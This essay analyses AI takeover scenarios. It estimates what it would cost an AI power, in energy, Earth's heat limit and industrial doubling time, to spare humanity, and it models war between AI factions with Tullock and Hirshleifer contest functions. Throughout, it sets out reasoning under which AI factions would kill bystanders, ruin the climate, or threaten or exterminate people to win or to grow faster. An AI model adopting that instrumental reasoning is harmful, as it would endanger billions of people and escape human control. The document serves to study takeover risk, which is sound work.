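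The biosphere is still a substantial amount of fuel by present standards. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, so the biosphere could supply it for more than 30 years. Known coal reserves hold roughly as much energy and are easier to collect. The biosphere would be worth very little to a faction that planned to use the Sun. If burning it saved a full 1.4 days, the faction would gain about one part in 1.3 trillion of the galaxies it could reach. In his reply to Soares, Christiano called the gain a rounding error compared with the delay from keeping Earth livable.

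As a source of energy, land is worth more to a machine faction than the plants growing on it. Burning the vegetation from an average square metre of land in a power station might produce 46 megajoules of electricity. A solar panel on the same spot, converting a fifth of the sunlight that reached it, would produce that much in about two weeks and keep producing more. So even a faction with no interest in burning forests might clear them, along with farmland, to make room for panels.

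### How much heat Earth can take

Christiano thinks that the by-products of rapid industrialisation, which would wreck the climate, are a much more important danger than a Dyson sphere that blocks the Sun. Even a perfectly clean industry would produce one such by-product, waste heat, because nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat.

Earth absorbs an average of 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. An industry that released 1% as much heat would run at 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 60 times humanity's present energy use, and would add 2.4 watts to every square metre. Climate scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. The waste heat should therefore cause a warming of

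2.4 ÷ 3.9 × 3 °C ≈ 1.8 °C

An industry that released heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the planet by between 1.5 and 2.5 °C, based on the likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C for doubled carbon dioxide. This would add to the warming that greenhouse gases have already caused. An industry ten times larger would release heat equal to 10% of absorbed sunlight, and simple scaling gives 18 °C of warming. The estimate is far from reliable at that level, but this much heat would almost certainly make much of the planet deadly.

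The full warming would take centuries, because the oceans absorb heat slowly. A month of waste heat at the 1% level would warm the top hundred metres of ocean by only about 0.02 °C, though the land around the machines would heat up much faster. A short burst of industry could therefore go well beyond the limit without destroying the global climate.

Redwood Research imagines that an AI might boil away the oceans. This would take about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in nearly 700 years. People without shelters would die long before the oceans boiled.

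A faction could partly get around the limit. Solar panels on the ground add less heat than reactors, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same light anyway. Panels on bright desert sand, though, would absorb light that the sand now reflects. Generating 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts this way would also require covering about a fifth of Earth's land with panels, twice the area now under crops. The faction could also build a sunshade in space. Blocking 1% of sunlight would roughly cancel the heat from an industry of this size, but the shade would have to be larger than a million square kilometres, and an enemy could attack it.

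Keeping Earth habitable would limit industry, but a power that accepted about 2 °C of warming could still run 60 times as much industry as people do now. To grow further, it would have to expand in space, where its heat would not reach the bystanders.

### Earth as a battlefield

A faction may have military reasons to attack a place that has no economic value to it. As long as its enemy makes chips and rockets on Earth, destroying the factories that make them could decide the war. Many of these factories, and the power lines and ports that supply them, are near people. A large share of the factories that make the most advanced chips is in Taiwan.

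Earth is also a good place to hide. A large computer in orbit gives off heat against a cold sky, and anyone tracking it can predict where it will be an hour later. Rock or several kilometres of water would block most sensors if the computer sat under a mountain or on the seabed, where it could also spread its heat through the surrounding water. The atmosphere gives some protection that satellites lack, with about ten tonnes of air above every square metre of ground at sea level. In 1962, Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test 400 kilometres up, filled nearby space with radiation that crippled several satellites.

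Strategists who study war between states disagree about whether forces on Earth or forces in orbit have the advantage. In *Astropolitik* (2002), Everett Dolman argued that a state that controlled low Earth orbit could control everyone else's access to space, and he wanted the United States to take that position. A rocket climbing from the ground is hot, easy to see and slow at first, so weapons already in orbit could attack it before it became a threat. A kilogram moving at orbital speed also has about seven times the energy of a kilogram of TNT, though it loses some of that energy to the air on the way down.

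In *War in Space* (2020), Bleddyn Bowen compares Earth's orbits to a coastline. Ships near a coast are within range of guns on the shore, and satellites are within range of weapons on the ground. Physics supports the comparison, because a missile can hit a satellite by rising into its path without entering orbit. Reaching a height of 500 kilometres takes about 4.5 megajoules per kilogram, around a seventh of the energy needed to orbit at that height, and the satellite's own speed makes the collision destructive. China, the United States, India and Russia have all destroyed their own satellites with missiles launched from the surface.

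Large numbers would give the satellites some protection. Turyshev calculates that a one-gigawatt network of 10,000 satellites would lose only 0.01% of its computing power with each one destroyed. But if the satellites fly close together, debris from one could hit many others. In the cluster that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe, 81 satellites fly within a kilometre of the centre, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart.

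The balance changes when one side is much farther away. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Daniel Deudney warns that expansion into the solar system would make catastrophe more likely, partly because the technology for deflecting an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. A stony asteroid 100 metres across, arriving at 20 kilometres per second, would release about as much energy as 75 million tonnes of TNT. It might take months or years to arrive, and the defender could try to divert it. But a planet cannot move out of the way, and a faction scattered among thousands of asteroids has no single home for an enemy to hit.

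Bowen's argument seems the better guide while both sides depend on factories on the ground, because they can keep launching missiles and replacement satellites from Earth. Deudney's becomes more relevant once a faction can repair and arm itself with materials from space. Bystanders have little reason for comfort in either case, since the most valuable targets are on Earth in the first kind of war, and one side has weapons that could devastate the whole planet in the second.

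A faction might also attack Earth just to deny it to an enemy. It could destroy launch sites, fill low orbits with debris or ruin the land an enemy would need for solar panels. Denial is particularly dangerous for bystanders because the attacker has no reason to keep anything intact. A faction that wants a region's factories will try not to wreck them, but one that only wants to keep them from its enemy can poison or burn the whole region.

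### Which assets keep their value

Earth loses most of its economic advantages once a faction has built mines, factories and power plants elsewhere. The faction no longer needs Earth's factories, because it has copies or better ones. It also no longer needs Earth's launch sites when most of its cargo starts from places with weaker gravity. Earth's rich ores still save work, but only for products that stay on Earth or are worth launching. A curious faction might value the biosphere's genetic information, but stored samples and digital records could preserve much of it without a living planet.

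Earth would still be valuable for its mass. Redwood Research mentions that AIs might take the whole planet apart for material. Overcoming Earth's gravity to do so would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, roughly the Sun's entire output for a week. Mercury has about a twentieth of Earth's mass, and taking it apart would require only about an eighth as much energy per kilogram. A faction that wanted building material would therefore have good reason to start with Mercury, the Moon and the asteroids. It might still dismantle Earth eventually if it wanted all the material it could get.

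Earth's hiding places would keep their military value long after the factories had moved. Rock and seawater would still conceal a command centre, and a small force on Earth could threaten anything in low orbit. An enemy that suspected such a force was there might bombard the planet even though neither side needed it for industry.

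## Why sparing humanity costs most early in an AI power's expansion

If an AI power left people the land, sunlight and climate they have now, it would give up about the same amount of energy whether it ran one planet's industry or a whole solar system's. That might be most of the energy it could have on one planet, but it is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The very low estimates of this share are all for a power that has finished growing, but the power has to decide near the start of its expansion what to do about people.

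### The price at each stage

To keep Earth habitable, an AI power would have to hold its industry to the heat limit of about 1.2 petawatts (1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts), 60 times humanity's present energy use. Far beyond that limit, the damage to living things gets much worse and the planet eventually loses its liquid water. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models this water loss for planets like Earth. The researcher Damon Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* that solar panels covering all of Earth's land would yield about 6 petawatts. An AI power that stopped at the heat limit would therefore give up about 4.8 petawatts.

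Shelters need much less power. A person eats about 100 watts' worth of food, and crops grown under lamps turn roughly 1% of the electricity into food, so a sealed shelter might use 10 kilowatts per person, or 80 terawatts for eight billion people.

| Stage | What the power could use if it spared nobody | Price of a habitable Earth | Price of shelters for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Earth's industry (a tenth of today's) | 20 terawatts, if it could seize and run the rest | Up to 90% | Out of reach, at four times the total |
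| All of Earth's industry, with panels on all land | 6 petawatts | 80% | 1.3% |
| Industry on the Moon and asteroids too | 106 petawatts, 100 of them in space | 4.5% | 0.08% |
| Half the Sun's output, collected at 25% efficiency | 4.8 × 10²⁵ watts | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 600 billion |

The 100 petawatts in space is an arbitrary point between filling Earth and surrounding the Sun. In the final case, where the AI power surrounds the Sun, the share of its energy it gives up to keep Earth habitable would rise to just under a billionth if it also had to leave a gap in its collectors for all of Earth's sunlight.

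An AI power would have another early incentive to harm humans, because burning fossil fuels would help it grow faster. Binder calculates that an automated economy could double in about seven months using today's fuels, but would need about 17 months on solar power. A power that gave up fossil fuels to protect the climate would have about half as much industry after one year as one that burned them, and about an eighth as much after three.

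An AI power might not need to stop burning fuel at once, though. If its carbon dioxide emissions grew in step with its fuel-burning industry, they would total about a trillion tonnes over three years. By climate scientists' usual estimate, that would warm the planet by a little under half a degree. A fourth year would bring the total warming to about 1.5 °C. The power could therefore burn fuel for two or three years and then switch. People would survive the warming, although the smoke would kill many of them.

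### How fast industry could double

Economies grow slowly today partly because nobody can manufacture workers. If robots and AI could do all the work, nearly all output could go into building more factories and robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such an economy could grow, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that output could double about once a year with 2017 production methods, or every 20 months if half of it went to consumption.

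The first doublings would be slower, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* finds that energy production would take at least two years to double even if the economy reinvested everything it could.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder estimates that better methods could shorten the later doublings to between four and eight months. These methods include removing offices and other things that only human workers need, building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and reviving older methods that used more labour and less equipment. For energy alone, he estimates that thin plastic solar panels designed to last one year could double in about 16 days, along with their cables, batteries and factories.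 He doubts that robots and chips could keep up, because their supply chains are much longer.

Economists mostly accept the basic mechanism. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the literature and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even if research were not automated. Economists disagree about whether automation would ever be complete. Jones and Tonetti model an economy with "weak links", in which every task is essential, so unlimited output from some tasks still leaves total output finite. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. If it has not, production would stop growing at a third of the heat limit, and the AI power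 would have a strong reason to keep its human workers alive.

Other objections concern particular bottlenecks. Production of most kinds of robot takes about three years to double on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*. Precision-gear factories currently limit humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times present output. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* thought advanced chips would be the main constraint. Binder answered that chips make up too little of the total equipment to hold growth back much, but admitted he had not studied them in detail. Another reader asked who would buy all this output. A market economy would need buyers, but an AI power could want the factories for its own purposes.

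Industry has to double 5.9 times to grow sixtyfold and reach the heat limit.

| Doubling time | Source of the figure | Time to reach the heat limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days | Binder, for solar energy supply alone | 3 months |
| 6 months | Binder, with reorganised production | 3 years |
| 1 year | Binder, with 2017 methods | 6 years |
| 4 years, then 2, then 1 | Binder, starting from today's economy | 10 years |
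| 20 months | Binder, with half of output consumed | 10 years |
| 2 years | Binder, without fossil fuels | 12 years |
| 3 years | Epoch AI, for robot production today | 18 years |

All of these times start when AI can do the work people do, and Binder does not think current systems are close to that. Even in the slowest case, a power would reach the limit within a generation.

### Why an early limit delays everything after it

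Suppose a power doubles its industry every year and reaches the heat limit in year six, but does not learn to build self-sustaining industry in space until year ten. If it stays within the limit, it starts building in space with a fifth of the factories and rockets it would have had if it had covered all of Earth's land with panels. If its industry in space also doubles every year, it remains a fifth of the size it could have been. Growing fivefold takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, doublings, so the power reaches every later milestone about 2.3 years late. If industry in space took three years to double, the delay would be about seven years.

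More generally, when industry doubles every *T* years, a delay of *d* years reduces its size at any later date by

1 − 2^(−*d*/*T*)

If an AI power doubles in size every year, a month's delay leaves it 5.6% smaller than it would otherwise be on the same date. The gap closes once the power has collected most of the Sun's output and can no longer keep doubling this way. By then it has lost only the month, which reduces the galaxies it could reach by about one part in 60 billion. The loss can therefore seem large or trivial, depending on whether the power cares about its size next year or its total wealth over billions of years.

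### Early incentive, late wealth

At one doubling a year, a power would reach the heat limit in year six, run out of land for panels in year eight and collect half the Sun's output in year 41. It would have its strongest economic reason to ruin Earth more than 30 years before sparing people took only a trivial share of its wealth.

How long the danger lasted would depend on how much the power was willing to give up. If it would give up 1% of its current income to keep Earth habitable, that would not be enough from about year six to year 15. If it would give up only a millionth, the danger would last until year 28, and if only a billionth, until year 38. Even if the power sincerely preferred that people live, and could save them in year 41 by giving up almost nothing, they would have been dead for decades, and making new humans from stored genetic records would not bring them back.

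A far-sighted power at peace wouldn't have this problem. It would compare the loss with everything it expected to gain over billions of years, and a delay of 2.3 years would reduce that by only about one part in two billion. The mismatch is dangerous when something prevents this comparison. An impatient power gives little weight to the distant future. A power made up of many AIs, each with its own yearly budget, might have no member that could spend now in expectation of wealth decades away. Others might doubt that they would survive to collect the wealth, especially if a rival was growing too. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* leaves open whether a country with 60% of the world's output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources. If it could, a power that accepted a short early delay might lose nearly everything.

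### Ways to bridge the gap

Shelters would let a power go beyond the heat limit without killing everyone. Suppose each person's share of a shelter takes five tonnes of steel and 100 tonnes of concrete. Using Binder's figures for the energy needed to make these materials, shelters for eight billion people would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ joules to build. That is nearly two years of humanity's current energy use, but only 11 days' worth for an industry at the heat limit.

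Running the shelters would take 6.7% of the industry's energy at that point. If industry kept doubling every year, the share would halve each year, and the lost growth would add up to a delay of about five weeks. Including construction, the total delay would be under seven weeks, somewhat longer than Greenblatt's guess of less than a month. Three years earlier, the same shelters would have taken half of the power's energy. Moving eight billion people into the shelters might also take longer than building them.

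A power could instead move its growth off Earth before it reached the limit. If it could build as quickly in space as on the ground, it would lose very little, because the factories it launched in year six would already be multiplying while a less restrained power was still covering farmland. But getting started would be expensive. One terawatt of computing satellites would use a twentieth as much power as humanity does now. Based on Turyshev's estimate of their weight, launching them would cost at least $7 trillion even at the hoped-for launch price, and roughly a year of the world's economic output at today's Falcon 9 price. A small set of machines that could make more of themselves from lunar rock would need far fewer launches, but nobody has built one. Until somebody does, every rocket will take steel and labour away from the growth on Earth that further launches depend on.

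A faction that wanted people to live could borrow against its later wealth by promising another faction a share of the Sun in exchange for leaving Earth alone now. But Binder points out that effective interest rates would rise sharply in such an economy, since anyone who lent a factory would give up all the factories it could have built. When industry doubles every year, the fair interest rate is about 100% a year. Between year six and year 41, a debt and the industry that had to repay it would both grow 34-billion-fold.

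Borrowing therefore delays the burden without making it a smaller share of a faction's output while rapid growth lasts. A faction that borrowed the energy to run the shelters for their first year would still owe 24 days' output in year 41. With billions of years ahead, it could easily return that much, but the lender would have to trust a much larger power to keep a 35-year-old promise that no court could enforce.

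### Weak AIs and human-run industry

An AI power also has the most to fear from people when it is weak. Christiano argues that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict with them. It might kill them to carry out a threat meant to make them back down, or because it had no other way to stop them from interfering. A very strong AI could protect itself from people using a negligible share of its resources. Redwood Research agrees that less capable AIs would probably kill a larger fraction of people while taking over. Redwood expects that, if industrial expansion did not cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of humanity on average.

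In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks that the early danger makes compromises such as shelters unlikely. People who saw that an AI's industry was about to boil the oceans would fight desperately, so they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills between 1% and 99% of humanity at only 8%, compared with 29% for extinction or near-extinction. His argument is strongest for an AI that people still have some chance of defeating. An AI with 60 times today's industry could probably force people into shelters without killing most of them.

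But a weak AI also needs people. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too. People run the power grid and make the spare parts, and AI chips last only about five to seven years. Much of the skill needed to make new ones exists only in engineers' heads, and companies that have tried to copy it have struggled. An AI could practise these skills before it attacked, but people would notice a secret chip factory much more easily than a secret intention. One reader objected that AI Impacts had done too little to consider how a clever AI would get around these obstacles. The reader accepted that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

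Binder's model suggests that an AI power would need human workers for several years. The model starts with almost no robots and has tens of millions within a few years, while the world's factories, mines and building sites now employ hundreds of millions of people. Binder thinks factory employment might even grow during the early boom. At that stage, the power would earn more by sparing the workforce than by killing it. The cost of sparing people would rise as robots took over, peak when industry ran up against Earth's limits, and fall as the power expanded into space.

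This early dependence would protect workers more reliably than bystanders. A power that needed a chip engineer would also have to keep the engineer's food, electricity and hospital running, and probably the engineer's family alive. It would have no such reason to protect a distant farming village that supplied none of these things. Binder's figures imply that industry, starting from today's economy, would reach the heat limit in about ten years. If robots had taken over most of the work by the second doubling, in year six, even the engineer would lose this protection about four years before that.

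## How war changes the price of sparing bystanders

An AI power without a rival could hold its industry back for a month to keep people alive and lose only about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies it might otherwise reach. Paul Christiano accepted figures of this kind in 2023 but still thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, mainly because of war. He argued that AI systems as a group would have hardly any more in the long run if they developed a couple of days faster, but that one AI that developed a couple of days faster than its rivals could end up with a much larger share of everything. To avoid losing, an AI at war with an equal might therefore have to grow as fast as it could or take what it needed from people.

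Christiano thought war between factions was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, ahead of an indifferent AI killing people for their resources. He argued that even if every faction preferred that humans live, they could still ruin the planet because each feared losing to the others.

Greenblatt makes a similar exception in Redwood Research's notes. He thinks a tiny motive to keep people alive would not be enough if several AIs were in a massive industrial race, could not coordinate, and would each have to give up a substantial fraction of their resources to protect people. Such a race could happen even if most of the AIs were peaceful. If even some of them wanted to expand quickly, Greenblatt expects that they would, unless the others reached an agreement with them or fought them.

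How much a couple of days matters depends on how fast the factions' industries grow and how much a small lead in strength improves the odds of winning a war.

### How a delay lowers the chance of victory

A contest function turns the two sides' strengths into each side's probability of winning. The best known comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to analyse how interest groups compete for government favours. If the two sides have strengths *A* and *B*, the first side's chance of winning is

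*p* = *A*ᵐ ÷ (*A*ᵐ + *B*ᵐ)

Two equally strong sides each have a 50% chance of winning. The exponent *m*, which Hirshleifer (2000) calls the decisiveness parameter in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, sets how much an advantage in strength raises a side's chance of winning. A side twice as strong as its enemy wins two wars in three if *m* is 1, and four in five if *m* is 2.

If the first side gives up a small fraction *c* of its strength, its chance of winning changes at a rate of *mp*(1 − *p*) ÷ *A* for each unit lost. It has lost *cA* units, so its chance falls by about

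*m* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *c*

When the two sides are equally matched, *p*(1 − *p*) is one quarter, so the chance of victory falls by *mc* ÷ 4. If *m* is 2, a side that gives up 1% of its strength lowers its chance of victory by about half a percentage point.

To apply this to a delay, assume that fighting strength grows in step with industry. If both sides double every *T* years and one of them loses *d* years, it has 2^(−*d*/*T*) of its rival's strength from then on. Its chance of winning is then

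*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 2^(*md*/*T*))

If *m* is 2 and capacity doubles every year, a month's delay leaves a faction with 5.6% less capacity than its rival and cuts its chance of victory from 50% to 47.1%. If capacity doubles every month, the same delay leaves the faction with half its rival's capacity and a 20% chance of victory.

If the winner takes everything and the loser gets nothing, the faction in the slower race gives up 5.8% of its expected gains by sparing bystanders, and the faction in the faster race gives up 60%. For a power at peace, an upper estimate of the loss was about a billionth, so the wartime losses are 58 million and 600 million times as large.

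Christiano's example was a delay of a couple of days rather than a month. At one doubling a year, a two-day delay lowers a faction's chance by only 0.2 percentage points, and at one doubling a month by 2.3 points. For two days to change the outcome as much as he suggests, industry would have to double within days, or a slight edge in strength would have to matter far more than it does when *m* is 2. Even so, 0.2 points is millions of times the loss from a whole month's delay in peacetime.

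### How much strength decides a war

The value of 2 for *m* is about midway between two estimates from real battles. In *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, Hwang (2009) fitted Tullock's formula to 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 188 engagements of the Second World War. The exponent *m* was 0.70 for the older battles and 3.42 for the later ones, so a slight superiority seems to have mattered much more in the Second World War than in the seventeenth century.

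| Doubling time of both sides | Chance of winning after a month's delay, *m* = 0.70 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 3.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 49.7% | 49.0% | 48.4% |
| One year | 49.0% | 47.1% | 45.1% |
| Six months | 48.0% | 44.2% | 40.2% |
| One month | 38.1% | 20.0% | 8.5% |

The doubling time matters more here than the exponent. If industry takes three years to double, as robot production does now, a month of restraint is a small handicap by any of these estimates. If industry doubles monthly, the handicap is severe even with the lowest exponent.

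These were battles, most lasting a day or two, and a war consists of many battles. Luck tends to even out over a long series, so the stronger side should win wars more reliably than single battles. If a month's delay lowered a faction's chance of winning each battle to 47.1%, and the war went to whichever side won most of nine equally important battles, the faction's chance of winning the war would be about 43%. An exponent taken from battles may therefore be too low for wars.

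Numbers are also a poor guide to who wins. Hwang's equation for the seventeenth century, which included army sizes and allowed for differences between armies and between wars, predicted the winner only about two times in three. In *Technologies of Conflict* (2011), Jia and Skaperdas report an analysis by Rotte and Schmidt of a large database of battles since 1600. Increasing the attacker's numerical advantage from about 2:1 to about 3:1 raised its chance of success by roughly 5 percentage points, while better leadership raised it by 45 and better morale by 27. The historians who rated leadership and morale already knew who had won, which may have biased their ratings, though Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that the bias was not severe. The measured effect of numbers may also be misleading, because commanders send reinforcements where they are losing and withhold them where they are winning.

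If leadership counts for this much between AI factions too, the one with better plans or better software could lose a month of industrial growth to spare people and still be more likely to win. Two factions that ran similar systems would not have this advantage, because their strengths would depend mostly on what they had built.

Tullock's formula has limits of its own. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought that it suited idealised battles, in which the ground is the same everywhere, both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effectiveness. Where a beaten army can retreat to a refuge, or the victor gets tired or distracted, he preferred a formula that uses the difference between the two strengths:

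*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*k*(*B* − *A*)))

Here *k* sets how much each unit of advantage counts. Between equals, losing a fraction *c* of one's strength lowers the chance of victory by *kcA* ÷ 4, so *kA* takes the place of *m*. If *k* stays the same while both sides grow, each doubling of their strength doubles the effect of a given percentage loss, so a tiny percentage loss could decide a war between two giant powers.

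That is hard to believe of large forces, because the formula gives a thousand and one soldiers facing a thousand the same advantage as two soldiers facing one. Hwang tested both formulas on the seventeenth-century battles and tentatively concluded that Tullock's fitted better. The Second World War data contain only ratios of combat power, so they cannot show which formula fits modern armies better. Economists still disagree about which to use. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, consider Hirshleifer's kind of formula as plausible as Tullock's for some applications.

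### How much a faction would have to value people

A faction will hold back only if it values human survival enough to accept a greater risk of defeat. Let *V* be how much more it values victory than defeat, and *W* how much it values the bystanders' survival. If its restraint would save the bystanders no matter who won, it should accept a month's delay when *W* is more than about 3% of *V* in the slower race, or more than 30% in the faster one. These figures assume an exponent of 2.

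Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive to keep people alive, meaning one that values them at more than a thousandth of the prize. He thinks a motive that large would probably overcome obstacles that could defeat a tiny one. A faction that valued people at exactly a thousandth of the prize would accept a delay of about one day to spare them if its industry doubled every year, and about two hours if it doubled every month. A faction that valued them at a billionth, which would be plenty in peacetime, would wait a tenth of a second at the yearly rate. So in a war between equals, many of the motives Greenblatt counts as large could be too weak to keep people alive.

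Sparing people becomes harder still if the enemy is indifferent to them and would kill them after winning. The faction's restraint then saves them only if the faction wins, so it gives up the same chance of victory for a smaller chance of saving them. For restraint to be worthwhile, the faction has to value them at no less than 6% of the prize in the slower race and one and a half times the prize in the faster race.

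A faction that cared only about how many people survived might therefore also refuse to hold back. At one doubling a year, full restraint gives it a 47.1% chance of saving everyone, while full speed gives it a 50% chance of saving whoever its own industry has not killed. Full speed saves more people on average as long as that industry kills less than 5.8% of humanity, or about 460 million people. At one doubling a month, this threshold rises to 60%, or 4.8 billion people.

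This reasoning would be very easy to abuse. A faction that overestimated how much speed would help it, or how likely its enemy was to kill everyone, could kill hundreds of millions of people while sincerely believing it was protecting humanity. The faction would also have to be honest with itself about whether it wanted to save people or to win.

### Overwhelming superiority

War reduces slack most when the two sides are equally strong, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50%. If *m* is 2, a faction a hundred times stronger than its enemy has about one chance in 10,000 of losing. If strength doubles every year, a month's delay raises this to about one in 8,900. The added risk is about one in 82,000, about 2,400 times smaller than the risk the same delay adds between equals.

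Sparing bystanders still adds far more risk than it does in peacetime. To reduce the added risk to a billionth, the faction would need to be about 11,000 times stronger than its enemy, or only about 270 times stronger with the exponent from the Second World War. When strength has more effect on who wins, holding back against an equal is riskier, but a faction needs a smaller lead before it can hold back with little risk.

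The weaker side would also lose little by sparing people, because it has almost no chance of winning anyway. A month's delay would remove 11% of that chance, an expected loss of only about one ninety-thousandth of the prize. If it valued human survival at a ten-thousandth of the prize, it would accept the delay. However, a faction facing certain defeat might look for anything that could save it, including threats against people its enemy wanted to protect.

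### Resources that do not limit the war effort

The critical path of a large project is the chain of tasks that determines when the project will finish. A small delay to any other task does not delay the project. Similarly, if a faction can build only as many weapons as it has chips for, it could use its leftover steel and concrete to shelter people without weakening itself.

The resources needed to spare bystanders depend on how a faction does it. Sheltering eight billion people with five tonnes of steel each would take 40 billion tonnes, or about 20 years of current world steel output. A faction is unlikely to happen to have that much spare steel, at least early on. It could more easily leave existing grain stores and water pumps alone, or put a new launch site a hundred kilometres from a city instead of next to it.

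A capable planner would also find uses for idle steelworks, so spare resources should be most plentiful when a war starts and dwindle as each side reorganises around its bottlenecks. Once everything a faction owns contributes to its growth, the effect of even a small, regular diversion of resources compounds. If it devotes 1% of its output to people through five doublings, it ends up 3.4% weaker than a rival that devotes nothing, which lowers its chance of victory by 1.7 percentage points.

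### Stalemate and surrender

Neither side may be able to force a win. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe versions of the formula that allow for this. In one of them, the first side's chance of winning is

*p* = *A*ᵐ ÷ (*A*ᵐ + *qB*ᵐ)

where *q* is greater than 1, and a larger *q* makes a draw more likely. If *q* is 9, two equal sides each have a 10% chance of winning, and the other 80% of the time they draw. With *m* at 2 and one doubling a year, a month's delay lowers a faction's chance of winning to 9.0% and raises its enemy's to 11.1%. If a draw is worth half a victory, the delay loses the faction about 1% of the prize, roughly a third of what it would lose in a war that someone had to win.

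Strong defences on both sides could produce a stalemate like this, and a faction that felt safe behind them could have room to consider bystanders if it expected the stalemate to last. If both sides thought that one more doubling would break it, they would have as much reason to race as before. A stalemate also leaves no slack when two armies keep destroying each other's equipment along a fixed front.

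Surrender could end a war before either side had used up all its resources. Under Tullock's formula, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an enemy that commits anything, so neither side ever stops fighting. Hirshleifer's formula lets a side that gives up keep something. In his example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The second side does best to commit nothing and keep the 6.7% that the victor fails to take, while the first commits about 66 and gets the rest. An AI faction might likewise give up if it could keep a few asteroids by doing so. The bystanders would then depend on the winner, which would again have resources to spare.

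### Restraint on both sides

If both factions give up the same fraction of their strength to spare people, it cancels out of Tullock's formula:

((1 − *c*)*A*)ᵐ ÷ (((1 − *c*)*A*)ᵐ + ((1 − *c*)*B*)ᵐ) = *A*ᵐ ÷ (*A*ᵐ + *B*ᵐ)

Each side's chance of winning doesn't change. They lose only the month, so they again give up only what they would in peacetime. This holds whatever the two sides' relative strength, and even two factions that cared very little about people could accept that loss.

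However, equal restraint has to mean an equal loss of strength rather than an equal delay. If one side doubles its strength every month and the other every year, a one-month pause leaves the first with half the strength it would otherwise have had, and the second with 5.6% less. If the two were equally strong before the pause, the first would then have a 22% chance of winning and the second 78%, so the faster-growing side would refuse those terms.

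A third power could also undermine the agreement. Three equal powers each have a one-in-three chance of winning. At one doubling a year, if two of them hold back for a month and the third does not, their chances fall to 32% each and the third's rises to 36%.

Each side would also gain by breaking its word. At one doubling a year, a faction that raced ahead while its rival waited a month would raise its chance of winning from 50% to nearly 53%. Complete disarmament is even less stable under Tullock's formula because, as Hirshleifer showed, the first side to build a weapon goes from a 50% chance to certain victory. He regarded this as a flaw because real rivals sometimes stay at peace. Under his own formula, they can do so if each unit of advantage has a small enough effect on the chance of winning. How useful this kind of slack was would depend on whether AI factions could detect and punish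 cheating.

### Whether the war would last long enough to matter

Soares replied to Christiano that one AI would probably win too quickly for a drawn-out fight. Fast growth supports his argument, because it turns a small head start into a large advantage. A faction with a month's lead is 6% stronger than its rival if industry doubles every year, and twice as strong if it doubles every month. With monthly doubling, a six-month lead makes it 64 times as strong and leaves its rival about one chance in 4,000 of winning. At that growth rate, two factions would stay within a factor of two of each other only if neither ever fell more than a month behind.

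Fast growth makes restraint most dangerous between equal rivals, but it also makes them unlikely to stay equal. Christiano's argument is strongest if something keeps the rivals close, such as espionage, shared suppliers or a third power that helps whichever side is losing. With slower growth, the rivals could stay roughly level for years, but a month's delay would matter much less.

A short war could still be deadly for bystanders. If both sides expected that whichever first reached some level of industry would win outright, they would race to reach it and could do enormous damage on the way. After a quick victory, the winner would again have surplus resources and could spare the surviving bystanders while giving up almost nothing. Soares expects the winner not to care about people, so this does not make him more hopeful.

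### When human wars grow long and desperate

Human governments have also had to decide whether to keep sparing civilians when they thought restraint might lose them a war. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) studied what leads states to target civilians, using data on wars between states from 1816 to 2003. His multivariate analysis estimated how strongly each factor was associated with civilian targeting while holding the other factors constant.

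The two factors that stood out were desperation and an intention to conquer and annex territory. As losses mount in a long war of attrition, governments grow more anxious to win and to limit those losses, and they attack civilians in the hope of staying in the war and forcing the enemy to give up. A government that means to keep conquered land may kill or drive out the people living there because they threaten its army now and could rebel later.

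The first finding fits Christiano's argument fairly well, since states seem to give up restraint when it looks most likely to lose them the war. But the statistics alone cannot show that desperation was the cause, because starving an enemy is slow, and choosing to do it may itself make a war long. Downes also studied Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War and concluded that desperation was a plausible cause in that case. The timing suggests this too, since Britain announced in March 1915, after months of deadlock on the western front, that it would stop all goods, including food, from reaching Germany.

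Downes's *Targeting Civilians in War* also covers Britain's campaign against Boer guerrillas in South Africa, the bombing of cities by both sides in the Second World War, and ethnic cleansing in the Palestine War. Democracies as well as dictatorships deliberately killed large numbers of civilians. Such killing would have outraged many of their own citizens in peacetime, so an AI faction's ordinary concern for people might not be enough to restrain it in a long war either.

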